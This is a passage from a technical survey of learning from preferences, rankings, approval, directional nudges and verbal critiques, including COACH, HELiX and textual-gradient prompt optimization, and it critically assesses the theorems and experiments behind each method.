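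Zhang and Ying tested the method on a five-by-five grid of random rewards and penalties, where an agent takes 20 steps and 40% of its moves go in the opposite direction. The policy had 100 parameters. Before each update, a simulated panel of 1,000 judged 1,000 pairs, a million verdicts in all. The final policy earned an average of 1.94, versus 1.80 for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning (each ±0.09). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, earned −4.13, and a version that kept collecting new preferences earned 1.71. DPO's derivation assumes that an action always has the same result, which is true of adding a word to a text but not of moving on this grid. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against DPO for language models, and the gain over the reward model is small for the number of verdicts used.

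### Rebuilding the reward

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) instead turn the preferences used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) back into rewards. They place an interface between the human judges and any standard learning algorithm. The interface supplies a number whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory.

The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions, from a class fixed in advance, that fit people's judgments so far. If these functions nearly agree on how much better the new trajectory is than a fixed reference trajectory, the interface returns that difference as the reward without asking for human judgments. If they disagree, people compare the two trajectories many times. The interface converts the share of votes into a difference, returns it as the reward, and discards the functions that do not fit it. Measuring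 every reward relative to the same trajectory shifts them all by a constant, which does not change the best policy.

The learner then needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards. It needs at most on the order of D²/(α²g²) human verdicts, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D measures how many trajectories can be surprising before the rest become predictable, g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. This number does not grow with the number of episodes, and Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards.

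That conclusion is less certain for long trajectories because of α. Under Bradley-Terry, if the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to 20, 1/α² is more than 10¹⁷. If people instead compared single actions whose rewards differ by at most 1, it would be only about 26. The paper acknowledges that 1/α² grows exponentially with the reward difference and conjectures that a sharper analysis could avoid this.

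### Gambles that preferences cannot settle

The same paper gives two examples in which preferences do not identify the best policy. In both, an agent chooses between a safe action that always leads to outcome B and a gamble that leads to either A or C.

In the first example, people always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the gamble gives A or C with even odds. If the rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −1, the gamble loses 0.25 on average. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, it gains 0.25. Both sets of rewards produce the same verdicts. The same problem arose with the novice and the expert, but here the average is over chance outcomes and the problem can arise with a single judge.

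Inconsistent verdicts can show how strongly one outcome is preferred to another, but only if the link function is known. In the second example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. Bradley-Terry fits these shares with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for A, B and C. A steeper link function with a bend in it fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that leads to A 61% of the time and to C otherwise is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second. The safe action leads to B, which is worth 0, so it is the better choice under the first set and the worse choice under the second. (The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make the safe action best in both cases.) No amount of further data on these outcomes can show which set of rewards is correct.

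The difference matters little in this example because the two sets of rewards conflict only when the chance of A is between 60% and 62%. The grid experiments also suggest that a wrong link function can do fairly little harm. When Zhang and Ying gave their simulated panel a lopsided link function, the reward-model method, which still assumed Bradley-Terry, earned 1.72 instead of 1.80.

Some preferences fit no reward, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For these cases, Wang and colleagues look for a *von Neumann winner*, a randomized policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. In a perfect cycle, this policy picks each of the three outcomes a third of the time. When the verdicts depend only on how trajectories end, two learners can find such a policy by competing, with a reward of 1 for the winner of each comparison and 0 for the loser. Each learner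 therefore still trains on a scalar, even though no hidden reward underlies the preferences.

### Ranking without scores

An earlier method, from *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023), uses human rankings without a reward model or link function. A person sees m random variations of the current candidate and ranks the best k. For every pair whose order the ranking settles, the algorithm subtracts the worse variation from the better one, then moves the candidate in the direction of the average difference. If the objective is smooth, whether or not it is convex, and the rankings contain no errors, the smallest gradient length over T updates shrinks as √(d/T).

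A full ranking of ten candidates worked better in their tests than picking the best of a hundred, even though the ranking settles only 45 pairs and the single choice settles 99. All 99 pairs share the same winner, so any peculiarity of that winner affects every difference. The full ranking also carries up to 21.8 bits of information, compared with 6.6 for the single choice.

On simulated robot-control tasks, rankings of five episodes worked about as well as five exact scores. Tang and colleagues then tried the method with human judgment on Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise and a text prompt into an image. They varied the noise, ranked the resulting images and repeated the process. Fingers and eyes became more accurate, and one picture gained the orange juice its prompt called for. When they guided the search with an automated score of how well image and text matched, some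 results were worse than the starting images. This evidence is thin because the researchers ranked the images themselves and report selected examples. The procedure improved one image at a time and did not change the model's weights.

The theory assumes a judge who ranks policies by their expected reward. Zhang and Ying point out that people instead rank single trajectories, which depend partly on luck. A policy that gains a little on 61% of runs and loses heavily on the rest would win most of its comparisons with a safe policy, and a learner that used only rankings would move toward the risky policy.

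### Approval relative to the current policy

Someone training a dog praises or scolds it as it acts, rather than comparing trajectories. Learners tend to exploit this kind of approval when it is treated as a reward, which is the obvious way to use it. For example, a dog that is praised for every step toward a goal can earn more praise by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that approval expresses how an action compares with what the learner usually does. The mathematical counterpart is the *advantage*,

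A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in s.

They tested the idea on online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, though the researchers had programmed the dog's every move. In the first two episodes, the dog crossed the forbidden cells ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright"), or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third episode, every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

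So people judge the same step differently depending on the learner's past behavior, but their ratings fit the advantage less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet these dogs got the lowest average rating, although it was not significantly different from that of the good dogs. Participants may have been judging the dogs partly against the best route.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the approval f where REINFORCE has the reward:

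θ ← θ + η · f · ∇log π(a | s)

If f equals the advantage on average, this update follows the policy gradient, because the baseline V(s) does not depend on the action. GRPO computes a similar quantity from its group means, while in COACH the trainer supplies it by judging actions against the learner's current behavior.

Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise when the policy nearly always picks the worst action, but it has an advantage of about −5 and deserves criticism once the policy nearly always picks the best. Praise for the best action shrinks toward zero as the policy picks it more often, so the update steps get smaller near the optimum, unlike fixed-size steps that use only the sign of the advantage.

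All this depends on the size of the approval as well as its sign. A trainer who said only "good" or "bad" would mislead a learner in the four-reader example. The guarantee requires trainers to give approval in proportion to the advantage, on the same scale in every situation. The dog experiment does not establish that people do this.

COACH did well on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Human reactions lag by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the algorithm credited feedback to the action six steps earlier and, through a fading record called an *eligibility trace*, to the actions before that. The record for ordinary praise faded over about two-thirds of a second, while the record for strong praise lasted longer than a whole training session. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviors in under two minutes each. To teach it to go to a cylinder,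 the trainer first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave strong praise when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER, an older method, fits a reward function to the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. It learned the three simpler behaviors but not the two that combined several skills. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behavior. After many rapid rewards for staying still, one more reward lowered the predicted value of staying, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action makes it more likely. The comparison is qualitative, and the only trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked.

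### When approval is not an advantage

Trainers may not give feedback in the form that COACH needs. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of each action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind, and the advantage.

They found that the original COACH ignores the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps later count only γ^t as much as an immediate one. In their example, going left earns 4 now and 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. Left is therefore worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9, so the learner should go right, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and learns to go left.

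Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γ^t and credits it equally to every action so far in the episode. When the feedback is the immediate reward, E-COACH's average update is the same as REINFORCE's, so it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. It also converges with advantage feedback, because the advantages of later actions average out to zero, and crediting them to earlier actions therefore adds noise but no bias. Shah and colleagues expect the original COACH to converge in this case too.

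For the 1-or-0 feedback, they argue that the original settles on a poor policy and prove that E-COACH finds the intended one. But the proof assumes that approval continues forever, and in a task with a goal, reaching the goal ends the approval. Suppose the learner is one step from the goal and γ = 0.9. Finishing earns a total of 1, while repeatedly stepping away and back earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ and so on, about 4.7 in all. Discounting therefore reduces the incentive to delay but does not remove it. The problem does not seem to have done much harm in their tests on a ten-by-ten grid, where E-COACH earned high rewards under all three kinds of feedback. It does not arise with advantage feedback, because the criticism for stepping away cancels the praise for coming back.

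### Cutting away objectives with nudges

A nudge gives a direction without requiring a comparison or a rating. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that plans its motion by maximizing a weighted sum of known features, such as joint angles and effort, plus a known term for reaching the target. The robot does not know the weights. A person watches it move and presses a key to push it one way or another.

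Let J* be the objective with the weights the person has in mind, u the planned motor commands and a the nudge. The method assumes only that

⟨∇J*(u), a⟩ > 0

In other words, the nudge must point less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest improvement, and its size is irrelevant.

The slope of a weighted sum is linear in the weights, so the condition holds only for weights on one side of a plane, and the algorithm can discard all the others. The plane always passes through the current guess, because the planned motion is already the best possible under that guess and the slope there is zero in every direction. Any nudge therefore implies that the guess is wrong.

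With one weight, this is a binary search. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup at the height its owner likes, somewhere between 0 and 100 centimeters. It tries 50, and the owner pushes it down, which rules out every height above 50. It then tries 25. With more weights, a plane through a guess near the edge of the remaining region may remove very little of it. Jin and colleagues avoid this by guessing the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With r weights, where r is at least 2, every nudge then removes at least 1/r of the volume.

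If all weights start between −R and R, the volume shrinks to that of a cube with sides of 2ε after at most

r · log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

nudges, or roughly r²·log(R/ε). With four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 55.

However, a small volume does not guarantee an accurate guess. With two weights and ε = 0.1, the final area of 0.04 could be a strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide, and one of the weights could still be far off. The method also cannot recover the true weights once a wrong cut has eliminated them. If one nudge in twenty points the wrong way, the true weights have only a 60% chance of still being in the region after ten nudges. The method can average several nudges before each cut, so that only their average has to point the right way.

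### Does the size of a nudge help?

Earlier methods for learning from corrections used the size of each correction as well as its direction. They assume that the corrected motion is better than the original, an assumption that becomes harder to satisfy as the robot improves. If the ideal answer has 30 words, a correction to a 35-word answer must remove fewer than ten words to be an improvement, and a correction to a 31-word answer must remove fewer than two. The instruction "shorter" is right in both cases. Half of all possible nudges satisfy the directional condition, however close the robot is to the ideal motion.

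Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, with nudges computed from the true objective. The older method made fast progress and then became unstable with nudges of size 0.00125, and was stable but slow with nudges of size 0.0008. The directional method recovered the true weights with every size they tried.

In their user study, 17 volunteers from an engineering college taught a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. Each played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was running. With the older method, the size of a correction depended on how long the player held the key. A round counted as a failure if the arm had not succeeded after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

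| Game | Outcome | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Successful rounds | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Robot arm | Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor | Successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor | Corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

The differences in success rate are barely significant (p is about 0.03 for both games), while the differences in the number of corrections are far too large to be due to chance. Whether ignoring the size of corrections caused these differences is less clear, because the two methods also update differently. After each correction, the older method takes a small step in the weights, whereas the directional method discards a whole part of the region and jumps to a new center. This more aggressive update could explain some of the reduction in corrections, perhaps most of it.

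Players also needed far fewer corrections than the theoretical upper bound, which is 199 for the quadrotor's seven weights with R = 8 and ε = 0.1. Many different objectives send a quadrotor through the gate, so players could succeed long before the algorithm had identified their particular objective.

### Where the scalar reward comes back

Of these methods, only ranking uses no scalar at all, and its guarantee requires error-free rankings of expected reward. Zhang and Ying avoid a reward model, but they compute a reward gap for every pair of trajectories and discard it after one update. COACH also builds no reward function, but the trainer must give a number for each piece of feedback. Wang and colleagues' interface and the directional method both reconstruct the reward explicitly. In the directional method, the robot ends up with a complete objective and plans by maximizing it.

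Nudges without any size can recover such an objective because it is assumed to be a weighted sum of features. A nudge toward a lower but more tiring path indicates that, at this point, the gain in one feature outweighs the loss in another. Enough nudges on different motions determine the ratios between the weights, and the known term for reaching the target sets the scale. Perfect preferences among A, B and C could not determine whether to take a gamble, because those outcomes have no features in common and so nothing connects the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. A critic who says "shorter" or "less technical" could reveal intensities in the same way, but only if someone had listed the relevant features of an answer beforehand and the answer's quality were a weighted sum of them.

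## What theory proves about critiques in words

The robot that learned from nudges started with a fixed list of features and only had to learn their weights. A critique in words can be about anything, including features nobody listed. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) replace the list with a set of possible text descriptions of the task and prove how quickly a learner can narrow that set down.

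In each round, the learner takes an action, such as writing an answer, and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The measure of success is regret, here the total reward lost by not taking the best action in every round. The learner gets better at choosing actions without any change to network weights.

### Hypotheses and a way to test them

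A *hypothesis* is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. In film recommendation, it might describe one user's tastes. The learner starts with a possibly enormous set of hypotheses that includes the true one.

A *hypothesis verifier* checks a hypothesis against the feedback on an action. It returns a loss of 0 if the two are consistent and up to 1 if they aren't. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, which can expose an error without proving that a program is correct.

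The paper's example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads or tails and is told "match" or "miss". For each hypothesis about the coin's chance of heads, the verifier returns a loss of 1 if the feedback would be impossible under that hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. If the learner calls heads and the feedback is "match", this rules out 0. The other two hypotheses remain possible after any number of tosses, because both allow heads and tails. If a critic added that the coin seems to favor tails, this would also rule out 0.5, as long as the verifier understood the remark.

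The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The learner can work out the reward of any action under any given hypothesis. In the coin game, it knows that calling heads succeeds 10% of the time if the chance of heads is 0.1.
2. The learner can consult a hypothesis verifier.
3. The feedback is *unbiased*: whatever the action, no false hypothesis has a lower expected loss than the true one.

The learner does not need to know how the critic turns opinions into sentences. The third assumption also allows individual critiques to be wrong, as long as the errors do not favor a false hypothesis on average. A critic who always asks for a little more detail can violate this assumption. If an answer has 33 words and the limit is 30, "add detail" fits the false hypothesis that the reader wants long answers better than it fits the true one.

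A verifier that accounted for this habit could discount the remark, because a hypothesis describes the critic's feedback as well as the reward. Whether feedback is unbiased therefore depends on both the critic and the verifier. If the critic asked for more detail regardless of the answer, the request would give even a perfect verifier no information.

Small violations weaken the bound only to a limited extent. If the expected loss of the true hypothesis can exceed the lowest expected loss by up to Δ, the bound on average regret per round gains a term of order √Δ, which more rounds cannot remove. With Δ = 0.01, this term is on the order of 0.1. It plays the same role as the floor b/ρ in the inequality for imperfect directions.

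### Counting the mistakes that can still teach something

How fast a learner can improve depends on how much each critique reveals about the reward. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*. A new action is *dependent* on the actions the learner has already tried if any two hypotheses that the verifier can barely tell apart on those actions (a total expected excess loss of at most ε²) also predict nearly the same reward for the new one (a difference of at most ε). Otherwise the new action is *independent*, and the learner could still mispredict its reward.

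The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at accuracy ε or some coarser accuracy. Roughly, it counts the informative mistakes that remain possible. "Transfer" refers to using feedback on past actions to predict the reward of a new one. The older eluder dimension, for learning from reward, uses the rewards of past actions instead.

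In the main example, the learner must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with S options at each step and a reward of 1 only if every step is correct. The table shows how the dimension depends on the feedback.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | S·L | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 |
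| Full solution | 1 | 1 |

With S = 10 and L = 5, the task is like opening a combination lock with five dials of ten digits each. Under pass/fail feedback, each failure rules out only one combination, so the learner may fail 99,999 times before opening the lock. If a critic names the first wrong dial, the learner can solve the dials one at a time, trying at most nine wrong digits on each, and needs at most 46 attempts. If the critic also gives the right digit for that dial, each failure fixes at least one dial, and the learner needs at most six attempts.

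Most of the drop from 100,000 attempts to 50 comes from partial credit, which a scalar reward can also provide. If the reward were the number of correct digits, a learner who turned one dial at a time and watched the score would open the lock within 46 attempts, as quickly as with a critic who names the first wrong dial. Only the critic who supplies the right digit would still be much faster. A graded rubric can therefore provide part of the benefit of a critique.

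The example also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of the answer, which is untrue of a trained language model. Suppose a model gets each of the five steps right with probability q and starts afresh after each failure. With pass/fail feedback, it needs 1/q⁵ attempts on average. With corrections, each step causes a failure with probability 1 − q, so the model needs 1 + 5(1 − q) attempts on average. At q = 0.1, that is 100,000 attempts with pass/fail feedback versus 5.5 with corrections. At q = 0.5, it is 32 versus 3.5, and at q = 0.8, about 3 versus 2. Corrections save the most attempts on tasks that the model almost never solves, where a pass/fail reward also gives no gradient.

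If each step has only two options, pointing out an error also reveals the correct option. For a hidden string of L bits, Xu and colleagues show that feedback on every bit reduces the dimension from about 2^L to 1. With 20 bits, pass/fail feedback would leave about a million possibilities to try.

### When words are at least as good as reward

Critiques can also be less useful than reward, for example if they are random text. Xu and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call *discriminative* feedback. Whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the verifier must be able to tell them apart from the feedback on that action. Formally, there must be a constant C such that

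(difference in reward)² ≤ C · (expected excess loss of the false hypothesis)

The coin game fails this test with the verifier described above. If the coin is fair, calling heads earns 0.5 on average, while under the hypothesis of 0.1 it would earn 0.1. The rewards differ by 0.4, but both hypotheses always have zero loss, so no C is large enough.

A different verifier passes the test with the same feedback. It scores a match as 1 and a miss as 0, then returns the squared difference between that score and the predicted chance of a match. If the coin is fair and the learner calls heads, the true hypothesis has an expected loss of 0.25, and the hypothesis that heads has a 0.1 chance has an expected loss of 0.41. The difference of 0.16 is the square of 0.4, so C = 1 is enough.

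For discriminative feedback, Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the eluder dimension for learning from reward. By this measure, learning from such feedback is no harder than learning from reward. The result compares two measures of difficulty, but not the number of mistakes a particular learner would make. A very large C also weakens the guarantee, because the verifier then needs many critiques to detect a difference in reward.

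Many useful critiques aren't discriminative. A critic who suggests one cut to every answer, good or bad, may point to a better version each time without revealing how good the original or the revision is. Xu and colleagues classify pairwise preferences and expert demonstrations as non-discriminative for the same reason. Such feedback can still make a task easy, because a learner who knows the best action doesn't need to know its reward.

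### HELiX

*HELiX*, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, starts with a random action. After each piece of feedback, it does the following:

1. Keep the hypotheses whose average verifier loss so far is close to the lowest, and discard the others for good.
2. Look for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and take it if there is one.
3. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and take the action that is best under it.

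The third step is a standard way to explore. If the promising hypothesis is true, the action earns a high reward, and if it is false, the feedback may show that. The second step avoids needless exploration. In the coin game, tails is the best call if the chance of heads is 0 or 0.1, and as good as heads if it is 0.5. HELiX would therefore call tails in every round after the first, without identifying the coin.

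After T rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D

ignoring some logarithmic factors, where D is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average regret per round thus shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The usual rate for learning from reward is √T, under which halving the average takes four times as many.

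HELiX has the slower rate because the theorem assumes only that the verifier's loss lies between 0 and 1. Chance alone can then shift a hypothesis's total loss by about √T, so the learner has to keep every hypothesis whose total loss is within that margin of the lowest. With squared loss, as in the second coin verifier, a much narrower margin is safe and the rate returns to √T. But the theorem behind this better rate also assumes that the learner knows a function that converts each piece of feedback into a scalar whose average is the reward.

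The constants are too large for the bound to predict how a real run would go. For the combination lock with corrections, D is 5 and N is 100,000, so over 10,000 rounds the main term comes to about 23,000. A learner who failed every round would lose only 10,000, and five mistakes are enough to learn the combination. But the theorem's bound on regret grows with √D, so feedback that lowers the dimension also lowers the bound.

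### Tests on Battleship and Minesweeper

A computer can't search through every possible text, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model. In each turn, the model writes three hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and proposes an action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all three, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, HELiX takes the action with the highest single score.

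Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on two games with a limit of 20 turns each. In Battleship, the agent had to sink three hidden ships, and the feedback reported hits, misses and the type of ship. In Minesweeper, it had to uncover every safe cell. HELiX earned more hidden reward in both games than the same model writing one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also did better than a version without the consensus check in step 2.

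HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the simple baseline, which could account for part of its lead. Extra computation cannot explain its lead over the version without the consensus check, which used even more tokens. All the agents received the same feedback, so the experiments compare ways of using feedback rather than comparing critiques with rewards. The feedback also came from a program that never makes mistakes, unlike most critics.

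To check the third assumption, the researchers read through ten Battleship games and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96% of turns. The theoretical algorithm discards hypotheses permanently, so if each turn carried an independent 4% risk of discarding the true one, that hypothesis would survive 20 turns only 44% of the time. The practical version can recover from such a loss because it writes new hypotheses every turn. These hypotheses are also much looser than the theory requires. In a published transcript, one proposes a two-cell ship, although the paper describes a game with ships of three, four and five cells.

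Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the language model to write plausible and varied hypotheses, choose the best action under each, and score actions fairly. They also note that the transfer eluder dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. If the feedback states the best action and the rewards could be anything, the dimension is infinite, but HELiX solves the problem in one step. The dimension explains why some feedback is better, but no one can compute it for a language model's real tasks, so it can't be used to measure how much better a given critic is.

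### Proofs that treat critiques as gradients

Other proofs apply the mathematics of gradient ascent to critiques. The simplest is in the appendix of Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), *Feedback Descent*, a method that edits a text in response to critiques and keeps the new version if a judge prefers it. Suppose that a critique produces a step direction v that satisfies

E[v] = α∇J, with a variance of at most σ²‖∇J‖²

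for some α > 0. Suppose also that J is smooth and that its slope is small only near the best value:

½‖∇J‖² ≥ μ · (shortfall in J)

Then the expected shortfall falls by at least a fraction μα²/(L(α² + σ²)) per step. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and no noise, it falls by at least 10% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes at most about 22 steps, however many dimensions the problem has.

The number of steps again depends on the number of dimensions if each critique covers only part of the gradient. Lee and colleagues consider feedback that gives the slope along one randomly chosen coordinate out of d. Then σ² = d − 1, and with d = 100 the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

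These conditions assume a very good critic. The average critique must point exactly along the gradient and shrink as the slope does, so there is no lasting bias. The noise must also shrink, so the critic has to become more precise as the answer improves. The slope condition fails even for the one-parameter policy that chooses between a short and a long answer. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it holds only if μ is below about 0.0000005, and no positive μ works over the whole range.

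Lee and colleagues describe their results as motivation for the method, not as rigorous guarantees for text. They claim that methods without directional feedback slow down exponentially as dimensions are added, but they prove this only for grid search and random sampling. For smooth objectives, comparison-based methods need a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of dimensions, which is a much smaller disadvantage.

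*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) makes a similar assumption about a system that allocates scarce resources, such as a health program's phone calls to mothers. A manager states a preference in words, such as favoring older mothers. A language model converts it into small bonuses for each group, and a conventional solver computes the allocation. The system then describes in words how the outcome changed from the previous round, recommends new bonuses, and adds this advice to the model's prompt.

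Xiong and Tambe's theorem says that the process converges to an allocation that can't do better on either the program's main goal or the preference without doing worse on the other. The theorem assumes that the advice estimates the gradient with bounded variance and with zero or bounded bias, which they call their most critical assumption. Bounded bias isn't enough for convergence, because a constant error can stall gradient ascent or make it diverge, as Ajalloeian and Stich showed. In their comments on the assumption, Xiong and Tambe ask for the bias to vanish. The proof needs this condition, and a critic might not meet it.

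Their log gives some reason for doubt. The goal in that run was for older mothers to make up 50% of those called, and the first round reached 53.3%. The feedback reported success but still recommended a larger bonus for older mothers "to reach 50% coverage". The language model left the bonus unchanged, at the top of its suggested range. The share rose to 54.0%, and the feedback repeated the recommendation. Since the bonuses were identical in the two rounds, the change in the share was presumably due to chance, and advice based on differences between rounds can reflect chance rather than real effects. One log doesn't show how often advice keeps the same direction after the target has been passed.

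In *TextBO*, Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) use a language model to propose N small edits to a prompt, then keep the one that an AI critic predicts will work best. This avoids assuming that each critique is a good gradient. They prove that as N grows and the edits shrink, the chosen edit points along the gradient of the critic's score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The theorem therefore guarantees progress on the critic's assessment, which may differ from the true reward. The method uses real scores to undo edits that don't help.

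This proof does not use the words of the critique. It assumes that the edits cover every direction, but does not require them to be better than random. All the guidance comes from the critic's choice among the candidates, so this is a theorem about comparisons. With random edits in 100 dimensions, it would take about 10²³ candidates to find one whose alignment with a given direction is 0.8. The weight on uncertainty also increases with the number of edits, from about 1.3 for 10 to 3.1 for 1,000. In the limit, the method favors the edits the critic is least sure about, unless the critic is equally unsure in every direction.

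*Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes a proof that adding critiques to GRPO speeds up learning, because the model then learns from better attempts. This result holds only if the critiques lead to better attempts, which the proof does not establish.

In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026) give a proof that seems at first to allow for biased critiques. They train two models to fill in tax forms. A generator proposes a value for each line, and a verifier either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. After an objection, the generator keeps its value or revises it. They prove that training settles only where the gradient of each model's expected reward is zero, provided that the sum of (step size × bias) over the whole run is finite.

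This condition would be very hard for a critic to meet. With steps of size 1/t, the sum grows without limit if the bias stays at 0.02, but is finite if the bias shrinks as 1/√t. However, the bias in this theorem comes from reusing old samples and estimating advantages in small groups, not from mistaken critiques. An oracle with access to the correct values determines the direction of each update by rewarding both models. A mistaken objection may lead to a bad revision, but that revision receives a reward of 0, so training discourages it. The theorem therefore concerns learning from scalar rewards in a task that happens to involve critiques.

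None of these proofs derives the quality of critiques from anything more basic. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that methods based on textual gradients often improve performance, but that the analogy with gradients does not accurately explain how they behave.

### What a critique would need

The theorems on signs and comparisons need weaker assumptions, and a developer could test at least some of them on real critics. One assumption is that each sign is right more often than wrong wherever the slope is not zero. For a critic, this must hold for every attribute at every stage of training, so high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose a critic's remarks about length are right 95% of the time for 70-word answers but only 40% of the time for 33-word answers. A test early in training, when answers are about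 70 words long, would show high accuracy, but training would stall at the length where accuracy drops to 50%.

A developer would therefore have to recheck the critic as the policy improves. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, the developer would need about 600 checked critiques per attribute to distinguish a critic who is right 55% of the time from one who guesses. Each check also requires an independent way to tell whether the critique is right, and for many tasks the obvious one is the scalar reward that critiques were meant to replace.

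Averaging and majority votes also work only when critics do not share errors. The errors must differ across prompts too, because every prompt updates the same parameters. A critic that misremembers a fact about chlorophyll affects few updates, while one that always asks for more detail pushes the parameters in the same direction each time. Shared errors are more dangerous for methods that permanently rule out possibilities, such as HELiX and the robot's half-space cuts, because these methods can rule out the correct one.

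Smoothness requires a small change to have a small effect. Expected reward is smooth in the parameters of standard policies, but the reward of a single answer is not smooth in its text. With a 30-word limit, cutting one word from an otherwise correct 31-word answer changes its reward from 0 to 1, and deleting the word "not" from a correct answer can change its reward from 1 to 0. Kang and Yoganarasimhan assume that small edits barely move a text's *embedding*, its representation as a list of numbers, and that the critic's score changes smoothly with the embedding. These assumptions do not make the true reward smooth. A critique that calls for a complete rewrite also asks for a large change, and even if its direction is right, only a comparison or a score can establish that the new answer is better.

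Finally, the learner needs to know how large its steps should be. A critic could help by indicating how serious each problem is, or by reversing its advice. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) includes a run in which early advice favored detailed reasoning and later advice faulted the prompt for encouraging long explanations. The critic may have been unreliable, or the earlier edits may have gone too far, as when an answer alternates between 25 and 35 words because each edit overshoots a target in between. If the edits did go too far, the reversal is a useful sign that the learner should take smaller steps.

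Knowing when to stop is harder, because a critic asked for faults may find some in any answer. The verifier in the tax experiments had the option to stay silent, and the share of lines on which the generator was right and the verifier stayed silent rose from 27.4% to 42.4% during training. But the verifier learned when to be silent from the oracle's rewards. TextBO rejects unhelpful edits by checking real scores. HELiX stops exploring without observing rewards, but this requires knowing the reward of every action under each hypothesis.

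## Critiques that guide edits to prompts and other text

The proofs about critiques assume that the critic's advice points in roughly the right direction. Experiments don't need this assumption, and the simplest ones change text, such as a prompt, rather than the model's weights. For example, the prompt "Explain why leaves turn yellow in autumn" may produce a seventy-word answer. If a critic objects to the length, another model can add "Use at most thirty words" to the prompt, and the next answer will probably be shorter. Editing text doesn't require converting the critique into a direction in a space of billions of parameters.

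### Propose, criticize and test

Most systems of this kind run a short loop. A model answers a few questions with the current prompt. A critic, usually also a language model, reads the answers and explains what is wrong with them, and another model call uses that explanation to rewrite the prompt. The system then scores the old and new prompts on a set of questions and keeps the better one.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) compares the loop to backpropagation in neural networks, which uses the chain rule of calculus to carry an error back from the output to each parameter. The software asks a language model how an answer should change to get a better evaluation, and then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. The paper calls this advice a *textual gradient*, which it presents as a metaphor.

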